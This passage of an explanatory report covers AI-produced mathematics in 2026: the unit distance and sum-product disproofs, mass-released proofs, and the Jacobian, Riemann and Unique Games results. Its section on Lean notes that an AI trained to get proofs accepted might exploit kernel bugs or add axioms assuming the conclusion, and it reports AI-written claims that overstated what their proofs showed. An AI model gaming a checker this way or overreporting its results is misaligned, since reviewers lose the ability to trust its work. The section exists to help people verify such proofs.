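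Sawin's formula left open the choice of several whole numbers and sets of primes, so others could improve δ by computer search. Emmerich used an evolutionary algorithm, a conventional method that repeatedly changes and recombines candidate solutions. The algorithm reached δ = 0.0152 in less than ten minutes on an ordinary computer, and a larger set of primes gave 0.031. By late May, Eric Naslund had reached 0.0358 by combining his own work with ChatGPT's, according to *Erdős unit distance exponent* (2026), an online table of records. Emmerich also mentions values above 0.036 from June. The upper bound of 4/3 still allows δ to be as large as 1/3.

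| Result | δ |
|---|---|
| Original proof | above 0, no value given |
| Alon and colleagues | 6 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| Sawin | 0.0141 |
| Emmerich, same starting primes as Sawin | 0.0152 |
| Emmerich, 67 starting primes | 0.031 |
| Naslund | 0.0358 |

If we take the two growth formulas at face value, Naslund's exponent overtakes that of Erdős's grid only when n has about 100 million digits. For smaller sets, the old grid may well still give more unit distances.

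### How the model found the proof

OpenAI (2026) described the system as a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. The company was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems. An AI wrote the prompt, which OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* prints in full. The task was to prove or disprove Erdős's stronger conjecture, and the prompt stated that partial progress would not count. Another AI system graded the answer as correct with high confidence before OpenAI's researchers examined it.

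OpenAI published the model's final answer word for word, but only a rewritten summary of its much longer reasoning. The summary, *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, includes many failed ideas. One was to build the points by adding up different selections from a list of unit vectors, which gives only about n log n pairs at unit distance. Others used roots of unity, powers of (3 + 4i)/5, and arrangements over finite fields. The turning point came from the possibility that the best arrangements need coordinates of enormous algebraic degree. The model had treated this as an obstacle, but now explored it as a possible source of counterexamples. The summary then turns to number fields.

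Arul Shankar, a number theorist and one of the nine mathematicians, noted that the model spent most of its reasoning looking for a counterexample. The prompt didn't suggest that the conjecture was false, so the model apparently chose this direction itself.

Daniel Litt wrote that the proof quickly convinced him. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thought the checking went smoothly partly because the complete argument fits in a few pages. The group also found that the model had made its task harder than necessary by using many splitting primes. Sawin saw that one, such as 101, is enough.

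The writer Gary Marcus argued that the proof was AI-assisted rather than AI-generated. In Computational Complexity's *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch sided with the nine mathematicians, who attributed the proof to the AI. People improved the presentation and simplified the argument, but the AI's original answer already contained a complete proof. A better reason for caution is that OpenAI chose one success from a collection of problems. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard University, one of the nine, pointed out that the result doesn't show how often AI has wrongly claimed a proof.

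### The dispute over its rank

Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation". He added that no earlier proof by an AI had come close to that standard. Litt called the counterexample the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself, rather than as a sign of what might come next. Noga Alon believed every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the unit distance problem.

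Gowers had first heard the news in a video call and mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether it might soon be all over for mathematicians, and was relieved to learn the next day that the model had found a counterexample. He explained that a proof would probably have needed a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He was careful not to say that the model had done this.

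Gowers suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the unit distance counterexample, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to let the degree of the field grow while using only small primes. Sawin thought the last hint would help a great deal but might not be enough. Gowers guessed that the complete list would be fairly short. Larry Guth and Nets Katz had brought unexpected tools into the subject to solve a related problem about the number of different distances among n points, and Gowers thought the list for their proof would be considerably longer.

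The main tools were not new. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument about ideal classes, and others had used towers of fields to build error-correcting codes and dense sphere packings. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had shown how to keep infinitely many primes splitting in a tower. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model did not invent anything fundamentally new. "It just executed like an amazing mathematician," he said. Wood criticised the model's paper for not crediting closely related work. She said it would be professional malpractice for a person to know those results and leave them out.

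Bloom thought a proof of the conjecture would have been "truly incredible", since it would probably have required powerful new geometric tools. The counterexample reveals less about geometry than a proof would have, but it shows that number theory is much more relevant to such problems than people had suspected.

### Why people had missed it

According to Bloom, to find the construction a good mathematician would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove the conjecture, believe that other number fields were worth exploring, and know enough about towers of fields to finish the argument. Few people had seriously tried to disprove the conjecture. *Erdős's unit distance problem and rigidity* (2026), a conference paper from the same month as the counterexample, still described Erdős's lower bound as conjecturally optimal and addressed the upper bound.

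There was also evidence for the conjecture, since mathematicians had proved that it holds for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. Gowers had thought about the problem a little, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture.

Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto tried families of number fields whose degree stayed bounded and made no progress. He considered letting the degree grow, but called this "a very scary dynamic" that often fails after a lot of work. A mathematician has to decide how large the primes should be, how many must split and how large a region to use, with little intuition to help. He thinks AI systems may have an advantage because they can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters than mathematicians".

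Sawin gave a mathematical reason why the right approach was hard to see. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose another field and keep it fixed while the set of points grows. Every such field gives essentially the same bound as Erdős's, and the bound improves only when the degree of the field grows without limit. Someone who tested a few fields of low degree would have seen no sign that raising the degree would help, and would have had good reason to give up.

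### The sum-product conjecture and other consequences

Within days, four mathematicians used growing number fields to disprove another well-known conjecture, the sum-product conjecture, which is usually attributed to Erdős and Szemerédi. For a set A, let A + A be the set of all sums of two of its members, and AA the set of all products. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} has seven different sums and nine products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} has ten sums and seven products. Evenly spaced numbers have few sums, and numbers that repeatedly double have few products. The conjecture says that if A is large, at least one of A + A and AA must have close to |A|² members, where |A| is the size of A.

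Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, built sets A for which the number of distinct sums and the number of distinct products are both at most |A|^(2−c), with a fixed c above zero. Their rough estimate for c is only 0.00000087.

Each member of the set has the form u·p, where p is a whole number in a large field and u is a unit. All versions of p are close to the same large value. A unit is a whole number whose reciprocal is also a whole number, such as 2 + √3, since (2 + √3)(2 − √3) = 1. The construction limits the size of u in every version, so all the sums fit into a fairly small region. There are few products because multiplying two units gives another unit, and many pairs of units give the same one. The savings grow exponentially with the degree, as in the unit distance proof.

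OpenAI's counterexample inspired Bloom and colleagues to return to the problem, but their proof needed much less number theory than the counterexample did. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board and credited it with suggesting one short lemma. They described the final proof and its main ideas as otherwise almost entirely human.

The conjecture remains open for ordinary whole numbers, which were Erdős's main interest. Lemley and Chew (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions*, proved that constructions of this kind cannot give a counterexample within any single number field, so the method needs number fields of growing degree.

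In July, *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) applied high-degree fields to another geometric problem. The author had hoped to reach an exponent of 4/5, but GPT-5.6 Pro suggested a different lattice that gave 2/3, the best possible value. Sawin tried to extend the method to the number of different distances and to unit distances in three dimensions, but found serious obstacles in both cases. A prime of size p contributes a factor of only about 1 + 1/p there, compared with at least 2 in the unit distance problem.

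### Novelty, significance and human reach

The result was new, and so was the central idea of producing points in the plane by fixing the primes and letting the degree grow. The techniques used to carry out this idea were mostly old. In AlphaEvolve's packings, by contrast, the novelty was mostly in the results alone.

The evidence that the counterexample is significant is unusually good, because it includes a rating from before anyone had a solution. Bloom listed the problem among his top ten Erdős problems on April 16, 2026, about a month before the announcement. Erdős had offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. Quanta Magazine called the counterexample the first historically significant proof from an AI model, and the sum-product result shows that the counterexample's central idea is useful elsewhere. A result worthy of the *Annals* would be at Level 3 on the scale that Feng and colleagues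 use, above anything their own system had produced.

Whether the counterexample was beyond human reach is less clear. Wood believed that the experts who wrote the companion paper would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one instead. But she added that without the AI's proof, nobody would have had a particular reason to assemble such a group or ask it to look.

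People might also have reached the counterexample in smaller steps. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos later found other constructions. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, separate copies of the model worked on the problem, and one copy passed summaries to the others. A paper published by Anthropic, *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*, disproves only Erdős's stronger conjecture, because the exponent in its construction still tends to 1. Tao's post describes another construction from Mythos, which uses little more than the square roots of ordinary primes and gives n^(1 + c/log log log n) unit distances. Tao could easily imagine people or AI finding this construction first, as a natural modification of Erdős's grid, and then improving it with towers of fields.

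The fast improvements to δ started from a finished proof, so they are weak evidence that people could have found the counterexample. The sum-product disproof is better evidence, because it needed a different construction for a different problem. Mathematicians devised that construction within days, almost entirely with their own ideas. They had all the skill they needed once they knew that growing number fields were worth trying.

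But the authors learned that from the model. The obstacles had been the gap between geometry and number theory and a shared belief that the conjecture was true, and neither showed much sign of disappearing in May 2026. Human mathematicians had the technical ability to find the counterexample, but they probably would not have found it soon.

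## How many open problems has AI solved, and how are the proofs checked?

Nine mathematicians checked the unit distance proof, which was short enough to read in full. Within months, AI systems were producing proofs faster than people could read them. OpenAI published ten results in August 2026, followed by 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems on October 6. Its model fully solved about 234 of the problems. Fewer than half of the manuscripts came with a Lean certificate. Mathematicians disagree about how well the number of solved problems measures progress in their subject.

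### Ten results in August, 372 in October

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists the August results, which range from group theory to cryptography. An internal version of Astra, then OpenAI's next major model, produced all ten. Two of the results together settle three Erdős problems. Problem 183, one of the three, is a Ramsey problem about how many points can be linked, every pair by a coloured line, without creating a triangle of a single colour. With two colours the maximum is five points, and the model proved that this maximum grows faster than exponentially with the number of colours.

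OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000. People then wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model translated each one into a Lean certificate. The ten were a selection, and the estimate covers only problems the model solved. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying the company had also tried other major problems "without success". Brown added that Astra was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new conjectures.

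*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems to produce the 372 results in the October release, a success rate of about 9%. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%, so it fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. The two systematic tests on Erdős problems earlier in the year had success rates of 1.9% and 2.5%, but they used different problems, so the comparison is only rough.

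OpenAI said almost all the results came from a single agent working from a single prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). Each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's normal computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly value at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the release cost between about $1,100 and $11,000 per result. At least one result, a major theorem about the Riemann zeta function, was an exception. OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for it, and Leech and colleagues suspect that it took far more computing.

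OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, with summaries of the model's attempts at them, so outsiders can't check how much guidance the other prompts contained.

### What a Lean certificate establishes

A Lean certificate rules out mistakes in the reasoning, but producing one used to be very slow. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had generated in 11 days.

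Even so, "the proof is checked in Lean" can mean less than it seems to. Kevin Buzzard explains why in his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) and gives four questions to ask about any Lean code, especially code that an AI wrote.

A Lean statement can differ from the informal statement it is meant to express. Buzzard gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that if a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. This is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement, but nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove than the original is more dangerous. This happened when AlphaProof Nexus first proved versions of two Erdős problems that used the wrong notion of density.

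A Lean expert can usually compare the two statements quickly, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, which makes sense because a wrongly defined group would probably leave a gap in the list and make the theorem false.

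The October theorem about the zeta function is much easier to check. Its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, which people have checked carefully.

**Does the code compile?** Someone has to run Lean on the whole proof, which can take a very powerful computer. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also runs AI-generated code in isolation, since it could in theory delete his files.

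A Lean file can compile without proving the theorem as stated. Lean gives only a warning if a proof contains the placeholder "sorry", and it lets authors add their own axioms, including one that assumes the conclusion. An imported file could also change the meaning of a familiar symbol. A Lean command lists the axioms a theorem depends on, and an ordinary proof should need at most three standard ones.

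A false proof could pass by exploiting a bug in Lean's official kernel, the small program that makes the final check. The kernel has had at least one bug that could have allowed this, and an AI trained to get proofs accepted might find another. Running the proof through kernels that other people wrote independently guards against this, because the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them.

Artificial Wasteland, a website written by AI models, describes a trial of the four questions in *The Footprint Moved*. The models tested the 26 Lean files behind the website's claims. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. After repairs, all 26 passed six checks, including four by independently written kernels. But 13 statements on the website had claimed more than the files proved. The sample is small and the models were checking their own work, but the result suggests that mismatches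 between formal and informal statements are more common than faulty kernels.

Published figures on Lean proofs for the October release vary. On October 10, Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete certificate at 42%. A month later, Buzzard wrote that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, which is a looser standard. He also found that for about 38 of 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and Buzzard had the impression that it had published before some of the formalisations were finished.

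By mid-November, nobody had systematically run all four tests on the release. Buzzard had no reason to expect failures, and people can still run the tests. But as AI-generated libraries grow, people have to check more definitions. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics but warn that a badly managed one would probably do lasting damage.

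### One sign error, three withdrawals

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts on October 7, the day after it released them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that all three failed because of one sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code, and Lean would have rejected the faulty step.

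OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts within a day, according to *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026). Leech and colleagues call these revisions repairs and consider them normal for research at the frontier of mathematics.

Three withdrawals out of 722 give a minimum error rate of 0.4%. The true rate could be higher because the corrections came within a day, when hardly anyone could have read the longer papers, and about 400 manuscripts had no Lean code. An error in one paper can also invalidate others that rely on it. For example, the release includes a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof depends on two other new results from the same release.

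### The 100 most-discussed problems

OpenAI chose which problems to give its model, so the total of 372 depends partly on that choice. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) instead ranks open problems by how often they appear in titles and abstracts in zbMATH Open, the main index of mathematical papers. In the six months before December 2026, AI systems, or people who relied heavily on them, solved 32 of the top 100, more than mathematicians had solved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a whole year was four.

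| Rank by mentions | Solved 1975–2025 | Solved since May 2026 | Increase in yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 96 times |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 | 39 times |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 | 57 times |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 | 47 times |

Some of these proofs may be wrong, but Binder points out that the increase would be extraordinary even if several were. Almost a third of the top 300 problems are now solved. Reaching that share at the earlier rate would have taken more than 25 years.

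Binder also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which Gowers had thought a computer might do by luck. In Binder's top 300, explicit counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results from the past decade. Disproofs of all kinds make up a third of both groups. The October release has a similar share of counterexamples, 78 out of 372, or 21%. The two samples probably overlap, so this is not independent confirmation, but there is no sign that AI depends on counterexamples more than people do.

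Binder has much less data on costs, because AI companies publish little about the computing they use. He estimates that finding a solution cost an average of $110 across nine problems, and that translating a solution into Lean cost an average of $940 across 49 problems. If these estimates are roughly right, checking a proof now typically costs more than finding it. The averages exclude outliers, such as a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that cost an estimated $2.7 million to find. For comparison, Binder assumes that a person would need at least as much time as a research paper takes, which he puts at about 0.37 years of full-time work.

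Mentions in papers measure how much attention a problem received. They are useful for judging its significance because mathematicians wrote most of these papers before anyone knew what a solution would look like.

Attention is an imperfect measure of importance, though. Mentions of a problem are easier to count if it has a memorable name than if every paper describes it differently. Large fields also produce more mentions than small ones, and some papers mention a conjecture only because they assume it is true. Counting solved problems leaves out partial progress, however important, and treats a routine proof the same as one that introduces a new method.

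The ranking does not seem to measure difficulty very well either. Before 2026, people solved about 1% of the top ten problems each year and 1.3% of those ranked from 101 to 300. If the most-discussed problems were much harder, the difference should be larger, unless the extra effort people put into them offset the difficulty.

ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) tries to rank importance directly. Language models compare pairs of problems by how central each is to its field and how much a solution would affect other fields, and a statistical model turns the comparisons into a ranking. Leech and colleagues report that the October release contains proofs for 90 of the top 500. The method can rank an important problem highly even if it has few mentions, but it relies on the judgement of language models, and ProofAtlas says that the ranking is not an expert consensus.

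Binder's count also gives some evidence that people would not have solved most of the 32 problems soon without AI. If people had kept solving them at the earlier rate of about 1% a year, around 29 would still have been open ten years later. That estimate is probably too high, since AI may have solved the easier problems first, and people would have solved those sooner too. But lack of interest does not explain why these problems stayed open, as it does for many Erdős problems.

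### Do solved problems measure understanding?

On September 11, 2026, almost a month before OpenAI's larger release, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but objected to using solved problems as a benchmark. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, because people needed new ideas to do it. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the proof for years, until students could learn it from a textbook. The medalists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and warn that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could work against understanding.

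By September 18, more than 7,000 people had signed the declaration. It is compatible with the AI results being significant, but it weakens the usual evidence for that, which is the number of problems solved. A proof that nobody understands adds one to that number, but mathematicians learn little more from it than whether the statement is true.

A few days earlier, Terence Tao, one of the signatories, had made the related point that good open problems are scarce. Anyone can invent an open problem, such as finding a digit of pi extremely far along, but most of these would teach mathematicians nothing. Tao compared using up the good ones to running short of drinking water while surrounded by an ocean. On this view, solving hundreds of well-chosen problems at once deprives students and researchers of the chance to learn by working on them, a loss that the total doesn't reflect.

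Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that the objections "will not age well". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that people's idea of understanding has changed before. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Groups of mathematicians could study AI proofs in the same way. Nguyen works for a company that builds these systems, but the precedent is real, and it also shows how much work such a proof leaves for other people.

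In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson answered people who asked about practical uses of the October results. He knew of no direct applications, but had no doubt that mathematicians could do "all sorts of new things" with the ideas once they understood them. He gave this as another reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics. The Fields medallists also think understanding matters, but Aaronson is much more enthusiastic about the release itself. He mocked a statement by the Association for Human Mathematics, which complained that mathematicians had not asked for the work, by imagining G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had told him to prove all those strange identities.

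Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' first impressions in the days after the release. Xiaolei Wu found "almost all the major open problems in my field" in the section on group theory. Some people still claimed that the solved problems in their fields were not so important, but Wu no longer did. Tim Santens had considered the result on the zeta function science fiction. These are gut reactions rather than reviews, but specialists are well placed to judge which problems in their field matter.

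Roman Sauer recognised one of his own methods in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. The method replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, a branch of mathematics about long-run behaviour. Sauer had used it several times, including in a paper with Sabine Braun. He called the solutions "deeply creative". His account is evidence of new connections between old ideas, and shows that an expert could follow at least part of the reasoning.

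Henry Wilton was much more critical. He cared about more than a dozen of the problems on the list, but thought the quality of the write-ups varied wildly. He also complained that OpenAI had not explained how it selected problems or how often its attempts failed. The figure of about 4,000 gives a rough overall failure rate, but doesn't show how the problems were selected. Wilton also objected that the papers named no authors, which he took to imply that mathematics is no longer a human activity. OpenAI had argued in August that listing human authors on a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent who did the work.

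Other mathematicians were more worried about their profession. Nicholas Williams pointed out that mathematicians also have to come up with good conjectures, but felt that the era in which solving problems set them apart was ending. Henry Bradford feared that bright young people might no longer have a reason to spend years learning the subject.

The unit distance counterexample offers some support for Aaronson's optimism. By August, OpenAI could list five later papers that built on it, including the disproof of the sum-product conjecture. But nine mathematicians had first simplified the unit distance proof and explained it to others. Few of the 372 results from October are likely to get that much attention soon, and Wilton expected that checking and understanding the proofs he cared about would take months.

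## Do the proofs of famous conjectures meet the criteria?

Between July and December 2026, AI models settled five conjectures that are well known even to mathematicians in other fields. A computer has checked a formal proof of each result, so there is little doubt that all five results are correct. People understand some of the proofs much better than others. Terence Tao explained the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture a day after its announcement, but nobody can yet explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis from beginning to end.

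### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns a list of the same length, with each new number computed by a polynomial in the original numbers. Some maps are reversible near a point but not as a whole. Squaring sends both 2 and −2 to 4, so the original number can't be recovered from the result, but no two numbers close to 2 have the same square. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space at each point, and a map is reversible near any point where the determinant isn't zero. For squaring, the determinant is 2x, which is zero at x = 0.

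The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, is that any polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere has an inverse that is also a polynomial map. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, the Fields medallist Stephen Smale put it on his 1998 list of 18 major problems for the next century.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample on July 20, 2026. He did so in a very casual post on X, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes, and had found it using Anthropic's model Fable 5. The announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work leading to the map, according to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, who checked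 the map in a proof assistant called Isabelle. It turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. But the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone who knows some calculus can check this by hand.

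Finding the map is much harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, Tao points out that the map has degree seven, so its determinant could have degree 18. About 1,300 coefficients would then have to cancel, but three polynomials of degree seven have only 360 adjustable coefficients in total. Tao therefore thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find such a map.

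Tao then explained the map in terms of multiplying polynomials. The product of a linear polynomial L = as + bt and a quadratic one Q = cs² + dst + et² is a cubic, and most cubics split into three different linear factors. Any of the three could be L, with the other two making up Q, so three different pairs give the same product. Doubling L and halving Q also leaves the product unchanged, but an extra equation rules out this kind of rescaling. If L and Q have no common factor, small changes to them can't swap the factors, so multiplication can be reversed near that pair even though it can't be reversed as a whole.

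The three points above illustrate this. They correspond to the cubic

s²t − t³/4 = t(s − t/2)(s + t/2)

with t, s − t/2 and s + t/2 taking turns as L, up to a sign.

This doesn't yet disprove the conjecture, because the pairs (L, Q) form a curved four-dimensional space instead of one with ordinary coordinates. Requiring the coefficient of s²t in the product to be 1 leaves a three-dimensional space, which becomes ordinary three-dimensional space after a polynomial change of coordinates. Tao could verify this step by calculation but had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen used simple properties to explain which combinations of x, y and z appear in the map, but they could not explain the coefficients.

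The counterexample is new, and using this kind of multiplication to build it appears to be a new idea, although the algebra is old. It is fairly good evidence of something people had trouble reaching, because mathematicians had the ingredients for decades and a well-known reason to look for a counterexample. But Tao's explanation fits in a blog post, and a person might have tried this multiplication map for other reasons. The conjecture's place on Smale's list is strong evidence of its significance, because the list long predates the solution. The conjecture remains open for maps of two variables.

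### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and the positions of its zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. Apart from the well-understood "trivial" zeros, all of them lie in the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that their real part is always 1/2. Before October 2026, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin region along each edge of the strip, and this region narrows as the imaginary part grows in size.

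OpenAI's model proved in a 199-page paper that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The zeros are symmetric about the centre line, so none has a real part below 1/8 either, and a quarter of the strip is now known to be free of zeros. The theorem lowers the proven limit on the error in the standard estimate of how many primes there are below x. There are about 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes below 10⁸⁰. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error in estimating that number is now at most about 10⁷⁰, and the full Riemann hypothesis would reduce this limit to about 10⁴⁰.

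Leech and colleagues note that the paper proves the same result for every Dirichlet L-function. These functions play the role of zeta for primes in evenly spaced sequences, such as the primes 3, 7, 11 and 19, which all leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. The proof therefore rules out Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros very close to 1 that had been an obstacle in number theory for decades.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that specialists spent the first two weeks working through the proof. It uncovered connections between old concepts, although mathematicians had long expected such a result to need new ones. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The proof relies partly on techniques that Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University pioneered. The paper presenting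 the proof also proves a new sieve, a tool for filtering whole numbers by their prime factors, and describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

The proof used mostly familiar techniques but took a new approach. Leech and colleagues quote a commentator who rated its originality as "nothing much", which seems too harsh. Dunn and Radziwiłł knew their own techniques better than anyone and had not combined them with the others in this way. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis itself.

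This makes it hard to judge whether people could have reached the result. Experts had the main tools and could follow the proof quickly, which suggests they were capable of finding it. But they had apparently assumed that the intermediate goal was out of reach. As with unit distances, a shared expectation about what was possible may have held people back more than a lack of ability.

The significance is much clearer. Radziwiłł said that the vast majority of the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker result. Jared Duker Lichtman, a specialist in primitive sets, called the weaker result the most significant achievement of AI in mathematics so far "by quite a margin", though he said so a month before the proof of the full hypothesis.

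### The Unique Games Conjecture

Suppose that every point in a network needs one of k colours, and that every link has a rule by which the colour at either end determines the colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by trying each colour at one point and following the links to colour the rest.

In 2002, Subhash Khot conjectured that the problem becomes extremely hard if a few rules have to be broken. The value of a network is the largest fraction of its rules that any colouring can obey. Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks with a value of at least 99% from those with a value of at most 1%, and that this holds however close the figures are to 100% and 0%. NP-hard means that no efficient method exists unless P = NP, which few experts believe.

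The Unique Games Conjecture matters because it implies limits on how well some hard problems can be approximated. In Max Cut, for example, the task is to divide a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Finding the best division is NP-hard, but a standard method called semidefinite programming always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum number of links. The conjecture implies that achieving any better guarantee is NP-hard. Prasad Raghavendra showed that the same holds for many other problems, so semidefinite programming would be the best possible method for all of them (Quanta Magazine, 2018). Avi Wigderson said that the conjecture "creates a theory" (Simons Foundation, *Approximately Hard*, 2011).

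Many theoretical computer scientists doubted that semidefinite programming could be so powerful. Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra nevertheless made real progress in 2018, when they completed a proof that it is NP-hard to distinguish networks with a value just under one half from those with a value close to zero (Windows on Theory's *On the recent proof of the 2-to-2 conjecture* (2018)). A post about this work, Windows on Theory's *Unique Games Conjecture* (2018), asked whether people were "halfway there".

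OpenAI released a proof of the full conjecture, with a Lean certificate, on October 6, 2026. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, looked at the paper that night. In text messages that her husband, Aaronson, published, she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built by a "crazy recursive construction".

A code here is a way to write down a colour with so much redundancy that reading just a few bits catches most inconsistencies. The classic example is the long code. With three colours, it goes through the eight strings of three bits, from 000 to 111, and records colour 2 as the second bit of each, which gives 00110011. A noise test chooses one of the eight strings, flips each of its bits with a small probability, and checks whether the recorded bit is the same for the original and the altered string.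 It usually is if the record comes from a single colour, because only one of the flips matters. A record that depends on many bits fails more often. The long code is very long, so researchers have also developed a short code. Moshkovitz called the new code "some alien craziness" and said it was neither of these.

Moshkovitz also criticized the paper, which she found so badly written that nobody could read it without AI. She complained that it cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied despite known impossibility results. She had to ask OpenAI's model Astra what the noise test guarantees, and Astra assembled the answer from passages throughout the paper. These were first impressions from one evening, but few people are better qualified to judge whether the code is unfamiliar.

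The proof's result, method and central idea are all new. Of the five results, it is the most plausible example of an idea that people would not have had themselves, which makes it similar to move 37. But even though the proof is strange, people might have been able to prove the theorem another way. Moshkovitz still thinks there may be a proof using the half-space code, which she considers natural.

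People were also still making progress. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Minzer received messages on September 11 about a rumoured proof by OpenAI. Three computer scientists then rushed to publish their own milestone result, which they are unlikely to have had ready if the field had been stuck. People might well have proved the conjecture within a decade or two, though probably without the strange code.

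The result is significant because it determines the limits of approximation for many problems. OpenAI's release also includes direct proofs of the main applications, such as Max Cut, that don't use the conjecture. These proofs confirm the applications independently, but they also mean that the conjecture is no longer the only way to prove them.

### The Riemann hypothesis

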